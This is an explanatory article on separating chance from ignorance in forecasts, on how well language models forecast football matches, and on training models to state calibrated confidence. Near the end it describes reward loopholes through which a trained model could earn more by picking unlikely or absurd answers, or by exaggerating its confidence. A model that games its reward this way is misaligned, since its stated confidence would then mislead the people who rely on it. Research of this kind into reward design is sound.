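Here p is the unknown true probability. The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew p, and the second is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing it. If p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, the second part is αβ/[(α + β)²(α + β + 1)]. For Beta(6, 4), this is 24/1,100, or about 0.022.

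| | Famous clubs, Beta(600, 400) | Little-known sides, Beta(6, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60% | 60% |
| Variance from chance | 0.2398 | 0.218 |
| Variance from ignorance | 0.0002 | 0.022 |
| Forecast after one more win | 60.04% | 63.6% |
| Forecast after one more failure to win | 59.94% | 54.5% |
| Chance of winning two such matches in a row | 36.0% | 38.2% |

For a single bet, the two forecasts are equally useful. A £10 bet at decimal odds of 2 has an expected profit of £2 under either forecast, and both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.24. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide now.

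The distinction matters to someone who can wait for more results or who bets more than once. One more win raises the second forecast, for the little-known side, to about 64% and barely changes the first. A bet on two wins in a row is also worth more for the little-known side, because winning the first match is evidence that the side is good. But one more match removes only about an eleventh of the ignorance about the side's strength on average, and halving it takes ten matches.

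The Beta split has its own information set, because it counts as ignorance only what further results could teach. Suppose the famous home side had a striker who was equally likely to play or miss the match, and its chance of winning was 70% with him and 50% without him. Then 0.01 of the variance that the split attributes to chance would be ignorance of the team sheet. That is about forty times the ignorance in the table, and a thousand more results wouldn't remove it.

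Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this can happen in an extreme form. In the example, all the training data come from one situation, while the question concerns another that depends on a hidden fact. More data from the first situation never help, but a single observation from the second settles the question. Similarly, if two leagues never play each other, thousands more matches within each league wouldn't show which one has the stronger champion, but one match between the leagues would give a hint.

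The uncertainty in Young's example is entirely epistemic by the usual formula, but not by the usual definition, under which epistemic uncertainty vanishes with more training data. Young therefore separates uncertainty that calls for more data from uncertainty that calls for different data. A calibration check won't reveal the second kind, because a forecaster who gives the best possible probability without knowing the hidden fact is perfectly calibrated.

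### Can a language model tell which kind it faces?

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to tell whether a model's uncertainty is irreducible. It studied uncertainty about the next token, the word or piece of a word that continues a text. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is unsure how to continue lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and more knowledge would not single one out.

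Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. When a small model was unsure about a token, they labelled its uncertainty epistemic if the large model was nearly certain and "aleatoric-like" if the large model was unsure too. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the small model's internal activations alone.

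The probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On new Wikipedia articles, probes on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 0.93 to 0.94, while a rule based only on the small model's uncertainty scored 0.54. The same probes scored about 0.8 on code. But these tests left out borderline cases, and including them lowered accuracy from over 85% to about 75% in one of the main comparisons.

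A second method needed no larger model. Ahdritz and colleagues showed the small model one of its own candidate answers, as if it came from another document, and checked whether the model copied it. They expected a model to copy the answer when it lacked knowledge and to ignore it when many answers were acceptable. The method's AUC was 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA models and barely above guessing for Pythia models.

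The method's weakness, as the paper acknowledges, is that it uses a large model as a stand-in for the truth, and the large model lacks knowledge too. This would matter a great deal for a match, because a larger model that hasn't seen the team sheet is just as unsure about the striker's fitness as a small one. The method would therefore label that uncertainty "aleatoric-like", even though one search could settle it. A record of what the model has looked up would be better evidence here than its activations.

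Later work has made only modest progress, and some of it concerns a different problem. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses "aleatoric" for ambiguity in the question, as in "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name the sport. Its method has a model write possible clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the interpretations spread. It detected ambiguous questions with an average AUC of 0.633, against 0.609 for earlier methods that also generated answers. This could help a chatbot detect that "who will win?" might mean after 90 minutes or after penalties, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the match result is.

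Another common approach is to train several models separately and use their disagreement to measure ignorance. Young tested this on eight small neural networks in a problem where the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. During training, the measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because all eight networks learned the same hedged forecast. Similarly, several chatbots that all forecast 60% may share the same gap in their knowledge.

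Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, come closest to addressing the problem of the two matches. They trained a small language model to turn another model's forecast into a mixture of Beta distributions, which gives both a probability and a measure of how uncertain that probability is. The model couldn't learn the second from results alone, because each event happens only once, and Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) receive the same score whatever the result, since both have a mean of 60%. So they also trained it on how far human forecasters disagreed.

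On questions from two forecasting platforms, the resulting measure of ignorance predicted forecasting errors more reliably than the models' verbalized confidence did. For one platform, though, Dai and colleagues had only market prices, so they used price movement over time in place of disagreement between people. This is a rough measure of ignorance, because prices also move when news arrives about an event that everyone already understands well. Dai and colleagues also left out sports questions, which they considered hard to model, so it is not yet known whether the method works for matches.

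## How well do language models forecast matches?

At the 2026 World Cup, language models that could search the web forecast matches about as well as the betting market, but not demonstrably better. The best evidence comes from the two studies with probability forecasts for all 104 matches, one by Ding and colleagues and one by Schröder and colleagues. Both collected the forecasts before kick-off, so no model could have seen the result in its training data.

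### Four models with web search

Ding and colleagues gave the same prompt to four assistants through their consumer apps. About 24 hours before each match, each assistant searched the web, gave probabilities for the three possible results after 90 minutes, and could place a virtual bet of up to $100.

| Forecaster | Top pick correct | Brier score (three outcomes) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 |
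| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 |

The four assistants had the same top pick in 92% of matches. In the other eight, three of the four agreed, and the market also rated these matches as close.

The paper concludes that no model beat the market. That is true of the Brier score over the whole tournament, but Grok and Claude had a slightly lower log loss than the market. On the Brier score, Gemini was also just ahead of the market in the group stage, and the other three models were ahead in the knockout rounds. These differences are so small that another tournament could easily reverse them.

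The market figures also come mostly from one bookmaker's opening odds. An assistant that searched the day before a match may have found newer odds than the ones it was compared with, which would make it slightly easier to do as well as the market.

### Seven models with and without search

Schröder and colleagues had seven models forecast all 104 matches with and without web search, at three different times, and with two prompts, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. One prompt asked for the most likely score first, and the other asked for the probabilities first. Both prompts gave basic facts such as the teams, the stage and the venue, but no statistics or odds.

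The comparison with the market used the forecasts made with web search two hours before kick-off, with probabilities first. The benchmark was stronger than in the other study because it combined the last odds before kick-off from 15 to 25 bookmakers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497 and the market 0.498, while the other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529.

Web access made a clearer difference than the choice of model. In forecasts made 24 hours ahead, it lowered the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512, an improvement with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.040. After a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make many comparisons at once, this improvement was still statistically significant, but none of the 21 differences between pairs of models were.

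When the models could search, they did so in 84.5% of forecasts overall, and one model searched less than half the time. Waiting until two hours before kick-off, which was still too early for the official line-ups, improved the score by only another 0.002.

### Counting correct picks

Two other studies asked models to pick results. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gave six models with web search a file on both teams and a bookmaker's handicap line, which shows the favourite. The models picked the right result in 63.9% of matches on average, compared with 64.4% for always picking the bookmaker's favourite.

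Each model picked between 8 and 14 draws, while 27 matches ended level after 90 minutes. We should expect this gap from a sensible forecaster, although Wang and colleagues treat it as excessive caution. If a draw has a 25% chance, one team nearly always has a higher chance of winning, so a draw is rarely the best pick. In the probabilities that Schröder and colleagues collected, draws were given a 24.7% chance on average and happened 27.9% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

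The ten assistants in *AI World Cup 2026* made all their forecasts before the tournament began, yet they got 58% to 64% of the group-stage results right, about the same as always backing the favourite. Much of the information needed to pick a winner is therefore available long before the match.

### What 104 matches can show

The confidence intervals for the scores are wide. In the comparison by Schröder and colleagues, Gemini's runs from 0.423 to 0.582 and the market's from 0.424 to 0.584. The intervals for all seven models lie below 0.667, the score of a uniform guess, so the models clearly had some skill, but their intervals overlap too much to rank them.

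Comparing two forecasters match by match is more precise, because an upset usually worsens both their scores. The interval for Gemini's advantage over the market runs from −0.006 to 0.008, which rules out a large difference between them on matches like these, but not a small one in either direction.

The observed advantage was 0.001. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of matches, so distinguishing a true advantage of that size from zero would take about 104 × 7² ≈ 5,100 matches, or more than 13 Premier League seasons.

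Comparing scores between studies is even riskier. The market scored 0.469 in one study and 0.498 in the other on what should be the same 104 results. This gap is much larger than the gap between the market and the best model in either study, and the studies' use of different odds probably explains little of it. The percentages in the two papers imply that the market's favourite won 71 matches in one dataset and 66 in the other.

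Recording five draws as wins for the favourite would explain almost all of the gap. A 55/25/20 forecast scores 0.6 lower when the favourite wins than after a draw, so five such changes would lower the average over 104 matches by about 0.029. The most likely cause is knockout matches that were level after 90 minutes and decided in extra time. The studies seem to disagree about the number of draws, since Wang and colleagues count 27 while the draw rate reported by Schröder and colleagues implies 29. A model's score should therefore be compared only with the market's score in the same study.

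Schröder and colleagues planned to extend their test to the 2026–27 seasons of the top Spanish, English and German leagues. The 1,066 matches in those seasons would narrow the match-by-match interval from about ±0.007 to about ±0.002. The extension would also let them test newer models. The newest model in their main analysis dates from May 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

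### Were the models underconfident?

Ding and colleagues found that all four assistants were underconfident, meaning their top picks won more often than the assistants had predicted. ChatGPT's top picks won 68% of the time, about 11 percentage points more than the average probability it gave them. For Gemini the gap was about 7 points. Schröder and colleagues found no consistent bias in the probabilities of their seven models.

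The two studies disagree partly because they checked different things. The first looked only at each assistant's top pick. The second averaged the seven models' forecasts and checked the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win separately. A group of home-win forecasts can include both favourites and outsiders. If the models gave favourites too low a probability and outsiders too high a one, the errors would partly cancel out in the group's average.

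The errors should still show up when forecasts are grouped by probability, but with five groups, each contains only about 21 different matches. For forecasts near 50%, chance alone can move the observed frequency by about 20 points in either direction, so an 11-point error would be hard to see.

Favourites also won more often in this tournament than market prices implied. In Ding and colleagues' data, favourites priced near 48% won 62% of the time, and those priced near 62% won 78% of the time. The market therefore looked underconfident too, although its probabilities are close to calibrated over longer periods. If the dataset does record some draws as wins for the favourite, that would explain part of the effect, since five extra wins in 104 matches add almost 5 percentage points to the favourites' success rate.

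Even if the results are taken as recorded, an 11-point gap over 104 matches is only a little more than twice its standard error. The four assistants made nearly the same picks on the same matches, so they don't provide four independent tests. This is too little evidence to justify raising every favourite's probability by ten points.

### Do the models copy the odds?

A model that finds the odds online could match the market by repeating them. The results of Ding and colleagues fit this explanation. The assistants' probabilities that the first-named team would win correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Claude mentioned the market or the odds in every forecast, and ChatGPT did so in 92% of its forecasts.

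But two forecasters can agree closely without copying each other, because both know which team is stronger. Schröder and colleagues found that the seven models agreed with each other as closely without web search as with it. If they had agreed mainly because they all found the same odds, they should have agreed less when they couldn't look them up.

The models were also fairly good without search. Their average score of 0.535 was 0.132 better than a uniform guess, which is about 85% of the 0.155 improvement they achieved with search. However, a uniform guess is easy to beat because it ignores even an obvious difference in strength.

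The remaining improvement could still come from copying. Search lowered the average score by 0.023, more than half the gap between 0.535 and the market's 0.498. With search, the models' explanations mentioned odds 60 percentage points more often, but also recent form 68 points more often and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often. We can't tell from this which information helped.

The explanations are also poor evidence of what information a model used. In the study by Ding and colleagues, Gemini mentioned the betting market in only 12% of its forecasts, but its probabilities followed the market closely. It may have reached those probabilities from information about the football alone, or it may have read the odds without mentioning them.

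A better test would give models the news but not the odds. In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) tried this for the last 56 matches of the tournament. They told a Gemini model to search for team news, ignore betting odds and name the three likeliest scores. The actual score was among the model's three in 23 matches, and among the three with the shortest odds in 23 matches as well. The model's first choice was right 7 times, compared with 11 for the market's.

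The first-choice result is very noisy, because a fixed baseline that ignored which teams were playing got 8. The main weakness is that Varghese and colleagues relied only on an instruction in the prompt to keep the model from using the odds. Match previews often print the odds next to the team news, so the model could have seen them anyway.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 forecast about as well as a prediction market, with the help of the market's own prices. The paper's forecasting test, Prophet Arena, used 1,367 events from the exchange Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sport. Each model received recent news and the market prices. On the two-outcome Brier scale, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, with overlapping confidence intervals.

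Yang and colleagues also withheld the news, the prices or both from the models on a sample of 100 events. Models with only the prices did almost as well on average as models with both, and models with neither did worst. News seemed to add less in sport than in politics.

A forecast that a model takes from the betting odds is still a good guide to who will win, but it adds little to the odds themselves. Asking several chatbots adds little more. Averaging the forecasts of the seven models in the study by Schröder and colleagues improved the Brier score by only 0.005 compared with the average model. Before the tournament, all seven models picked Portugal to win its group, with and without search, but Colombia won it.

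### Betting against the market

Matching the market is not enough to make money, because the bookmaker keeps a share of every stake as margin. Bettors also look for matches where their probability differs from the market's, so betting mainly tests those forecasts. If the market is usually right, many of the differences will be the bettors' mistakes.

This may explain why Claude had the best Brier score but the worst betting result of the four assistants that Ding and colleagues tested. It lost 18% of what it staked, while the other three made between 4% and 10%. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite and lost 24% on those. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made 10%. These figures depend heavily on luck, since Claude placed only 73 bets and this was a good tournament for favourites.

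In Prophet Arena, the favourable Brier score didn't lead to a profit either. Yang and colleagues calculated the return from betting $1 on whichever side of each contract was better value according to the model's probability. GPT-5 had the highest return of the five models they highlight, at 94 cents per dollar bet.

A bettor also has to decide how much to stake. The Kelly criterion gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, provided that the forecast is correct. If p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per £1 staked on a winning bet, the share of the bankroll to stake is

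(rp − (1 − p)) / r

At decimal odds of 2, r is 1, so a bettor who believes the chance is 60% should stake 20% of the bankroll. If the true chance is 55%, this stake produces almost no long-run growth, even though each bet is profitable on average. If the true chance is 50%, ten points below the bettor's estimate, a bettor who wins 50 bets and loses 50 has only 13% of the original bankroll left.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both tasks by replaying the 2023–24 Premier League season one matchday at a time. Each model had decades of results, detailed player statistics and the current odds, but no web access, and had to write its own forecasting program and place bets. Five models played the season five times each, with a starting bankroll scaled to £100,000.

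| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

All five models lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. The bookmaker's margin was about 5.3%, so a bettor whose forecasts were as good as the market's would expect to lose about 5% of the total staked. The last column shows that the models' forecasts were worse than the market's on the bets they placed.

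This looks much worse than the World Cup results, but here the forecasts came from programs that the models wrote, and some of the losses came from mistakes in running them. In one run, Kimi wrote a correct Kelly formula but never used it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. KellyBench is therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would answer a user's question about an upcoming match.

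Luton Town had just been promoted, and the data contained no Premier League matches for the club. A program with no record of a team can still produce a probability, and if that probability differs from the odds, the bet looks profitable. In one run, GLM-5 noticed this problem and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but it kept betting on the other two promoted clubs, for which it had only old Premier League results. Claude Opus 4.6 judged its program's apparent advantage in a Burnley match implausible but followed the program anyway. Grady and colleagues found no general method for handling promoted teams in 22 of the 25 runs.

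## Do the confidences that models state match how often they are right?

The World Cup assistants gave match probabilities about as good as the market's. Most tests of stated confidence use other material, such as trivia, logic puzzles and mathematics. On these tests, models' stated confidence is usually higher than their accuracy, and the gap is widest on hard questions. Some recent models do much better than others. Training can narrow the gap, but it helps less on kinds of questions that it didn't include.

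### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers get a model's verbalized confidence by asking for it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) showed each model one worked example, told it on most tests to reason step by step, and asked it for a probability between 0 and 1 for every possible answer. If the probabilities for a question didn't add up to 1, the researchers rescaled them.

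A model computes a probability for each token it writes, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users see only the text, so the stated confidence is the one whose accuracy matters to them. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons before answering. If its reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the token for its final answer will almost certainly be C, even if the reasoning was weak.

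Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. This works for trivia, because a model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time. It can be badly misleading for a match. A model that gives Brazil a 55% chance of winning and Japan 20% should name Brazil as the likelier winner all ten times. The agreement is then 100%, and the token probability of "Brazil" may be close to 100% too. Both measure how likely the model is to name Brazil, not Brazil's chance of winning.

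In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues) and *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans) showed that models could give fairly well-calibrated confidence under the right conditions. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested many ways of asking models how confident they were and found that the stated confidence was usually too high, though less so in more capable models.

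A model's internal state sometimes contains information about whether its answer is right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.554, meaning that a random right answer ranked above a random wrong one only slightly more often than chance. A measure based on the probabilities of the first token scored 0.701, and the best probe of the model's internal activations scored 0.837.

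Cacioli also reports an AUC of 0.999 for ten repeated answers, but that figure came from counting how many of the ten were correct. Counting correct answers requires the answer key, so the figure is weak evidence of how well agreement alone would work.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time.

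That average combines errors in opposite directions. On science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, every model except the smallest was underconfident. On logic puzzles from the law school admissions test, where the models got only 58.6% right, they were overconfident. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

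Michael and colleagues think the effect arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. If a model can't judge well how hard a question is, its confidence will stay near its usual level while its accuracy varies. Its confidence will then be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if the model isn't overconfident in general.

The researchers had to leave out some data that would matter to a layperson. They dropped 54 cases in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" instead of giving a usable answer, because they had no rule for scoring them. They also kept only the questions that every model had answered in the required format, which reduced the 230 logic puzzles to 86.

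### LifeEval, a test with known probabilities

A trivia answer is right or wrong, so we can learn almost nothing from one question about whether 70% was the right confidence. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to avoid this problem. They gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

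US life tables give the chance of dying at each age, so the true probability can be calculated. If the model guesses age k and the allowed error is r years, it is

the sum, over every age i from k − r to k + r, of (chance of surviving to age i) × (chance of then dying at age i)

The chance of survival takes into account the age already reached. Scoring doesn't require waiting for anyone to die, and luck doesn't affect the score. Sport is similar in that nobody can say how one match will end, but the market gives a good estimate of the probabilities. Life tables have one advantage over the market because they give the probability directly for the population they describe.

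On the hardest questions, which allowed an error of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Simple arithmetic shows that 34.2% is too high, because the range covers only three ages and more than one death in ten would have to occur at each of them, on average. On the easiest questions, which allowed an error of 20 years, the models stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest questions, but the models' confidence rose by only 46.

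The differences between models were large:

| Model | True probability | Stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Average of 6 chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |

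Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, made guesses that were hardly better than the chat models'. Even the best possible guesses would have been right only 56.8% of the time. But reasoning models were better at judging how likely their guesses were to be right. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

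Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. On their scale, 0 means roughly that confidence fell as fast as the achievable score, and 1 means that confidence didn't fall at all. Reasoning models averaged 0.17 and chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was about the same whether its guess had to be within one year or within twenty.

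The chat models also rounded more, giving a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. A forecast of exactly 60% from a chat model may just mean something between 55% and 65%.

LifeEval is a narrow test, because every question has the same form and the models may have seen the life tables in training. It tests whether a model can turn familiar frequencies into a sensible probability, which a match forecast also requires, but not whether the model's stated confidence allows for news it has missed, such as an injury to a striker.

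### Newer models

More recent results are mixed. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, and some asked for a particular word in a well-known book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. For each question, the models chose one of four answers and stated the probability that it was right.

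Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

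The human's score is more impressive than it looks, because a Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. The human got 70.5% right, and the same trick would have given 0.208. The human therefore gained much more from telling good answers from bad ones. (The paper's figures for the four types of question imply 66% right for the human, not 70.5%, but the comparison comes out the same.)

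On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly stated a confidence of 25%. They were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. Still, it is encouraging that they stated low confidence when they lacked information such as the team lineups.

A model that is well calibrated on one test may not be on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) includes a quiz about reading charts, with 102 answers per model. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was just as accurate, but its stated confidence averaged only 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint best in the previous study, averaged 97.8% confidence and was right 84.3% of the time. The quiz used only 34 underlying questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but Gemini's is large.

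The most extreme overconfidence comes from a test in which a model forecast its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state the chance for each. After they removed flawed questions and already-solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine problems, or 10.3%.

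| Stated chance | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. But they still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the ranking could easily be somewhat better or worse than it appears.

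Part of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems. Anyone who picks the items with the highest estimates tends to pick the ones they have overestimated. The same would happen if a user asked a chatbot to name its safest bets from the weekend's matches. But selection can hardly explain a gap of 51 points.

### How likely is a win, and how good is the forecast?

In LLM-SoccerArena, the models gave a separate confidence rating alongside their probabilities. How sure a model is of a match forecast can differ from how likely it thinks the forecast is to be right, while for a trivia question the two are the same number.

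Models use confidence ratings differently, so Schröder and colleagues ranked the ratings separately for each model, prompt and search setting before sorting the forecasts into groups. The average Brier score improved from 0.620 in the lowest-confidence group to 0.423 in the highest, and the share of top picks that were right rose from 49.8% to 73.1%.

The ratings therefore ranked the forecasts well, although a rating of 0.7 does not mean that the pick wins 70% of the time. It is less clear whether the ratings measured how much the models knew. One-sided matches are easier to forecast, so a calibrated forecaster gets a lower Brier score on them even with no better information. If the true probabilities of the three outcomes are 50%, 26% and 24%, the best possible forecast has an expected score of 0.625. If they are 73%, 17% and 10%, it is 0.428. These are almost exactly the scores of the groups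 with the lowest and highest ratings. A model that gave a high rating whenever there was a strong favourite would have produced nearly the same result.

A better test would compare matches for which a model gave similar probabilities but different confidence ratings. If the rating reflects knowledge, the high-confidence forecasts should be closer to the market's and change less when the model gets more news. Schröder and colleagues have published their forecasts, made with and without search and at several times before each match, so others could run this test. Until someone does, we can't treat the rating as a measure of the model's knowledge.

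### What different rewards teach

Companies now train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For questions with a known answer, the score, or reward, is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model is trained to predict who will win a match, and the home side has a 60% chance. If the model picks the home side, its average reward is 0.6, whether it says it is 60% or 95% sure. The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't discourage exaggeration.

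A Brier reward does. It is the Brier score with a minus sign, so if the true probability is p and the model states q, the formula for the expected Brier score gives

average reward = −p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

This is highest when q = p.

Training uses only wins and failures to win, not the true probability p, but the adjustments from these results balance when the forecast equals p. Suppose the model correctly states 60%. Each adjustment is proportional to the error, so a win pushes the forecast up by 0.4 units and a failure to win pushes it down by 0.6. In ten typical matches, six wins push it up by 2.4 in total and four failures push it down by 2.4. A single upset pushes the forecast the wrong way, but the effects of luck average out over many matches.

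This works when the question fixes the event. If the model chooses its own answer and then states its confidence in it, a Brier reward alone can favor an answer that is less likely to be right. Suppose Brazil has a 55% chance of winning and Japan has a 20% chance. A model that states these probabilities accurately earns −0.2475 on average by picking Brazil and −0.16 by picking Japan. It would do better still by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

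Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding the two rewards together, in a method called RLCR:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − 1 if right, 0 if wrong)²

If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is y − (c − y)². For an honest model whose answer has probability p of being right, the reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p², so a more likely answer always earns more on average. Brazil now earns about 0.30 and Japan 0.04. Log loss can't replace the Brier score in this formula without further changes, because picking Brazil with honest confidence would then earn about −0.14, less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence.

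Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions whose answers require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the model got 63.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. With RLCR, it got 62.1% right and had a calibration error of 0.03.

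On six other sets of questions, the improvement was smaller. The average calibration error was 0.40 before this training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward, and 0.21 after training with RLCR. An error of 0.21 is still too large for users to take a model's stated confidence literally, because answers given with 80% confidence might be right only 60% of the time.

### Training on real forecasts

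In these question sets, the uncertainty comes mostly from missing facts or faulty reasoning. In forecasting questions, the outcome also depends on chance. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a reward based on the Brier score. They used 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. They gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date, and they used each question only once because the model could have remembered the result on a second pass.

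They tested it on 1,265 later questions, using the two-outcome Brier score:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training brought the model's calibration error fairly close to the market's, but its Brier score was still much worse. The market's remaining advantage must therefore be mainly in resolution, which means its traders were better at telling which events would happen. They had information that a model doesn't gain from being trained to report probabilities honestly.

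Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, separated these two problems. They call the loss from failing to find available evidence the information gap, and the loss from stating the wrong probability given the evidence found the reporting gap. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them at several dates before the result. On new events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (These events often had many possible outcomes, and a uniform guess scored 0.771.)

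Most of the gain from training came from turning evidence into better probabilities, rather than from finding better articles. When both models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Giving the untrained model the articles that the trained one had found improved its score by only 0.016. With no articles, the trained model still scored 0.035 better.

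*FutureWorld* (2026) uses a Brier reward to train a model on questions as they resolve in the real world, and reports better forecasts after eight days. Football leagues could supply such questions every week, along with betting odds to compare the forecasts against.

### How the training can go wrong

One step in GRPO, a popular training method, can undo the benefit of a Brier reward. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division removes information about how large an error was.

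Suppose the home side's true chance is 65% and the model tries two forecasts, 60% and 80%. With a Brier reward, the 80% forecast scores 0.12 more than the 60% forecast if the home side wins and 0.28 less if it doesn't. The 60% forecast earns more on average, since 0.35 × 0.28 is more than 0.65 × 0.12. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, always gives the higher-scoring forecast in a group of two +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between them. The 80% forecast gets the +1 65% of the time, so training favours it. For the same reason, training then favours 90% over 80%.

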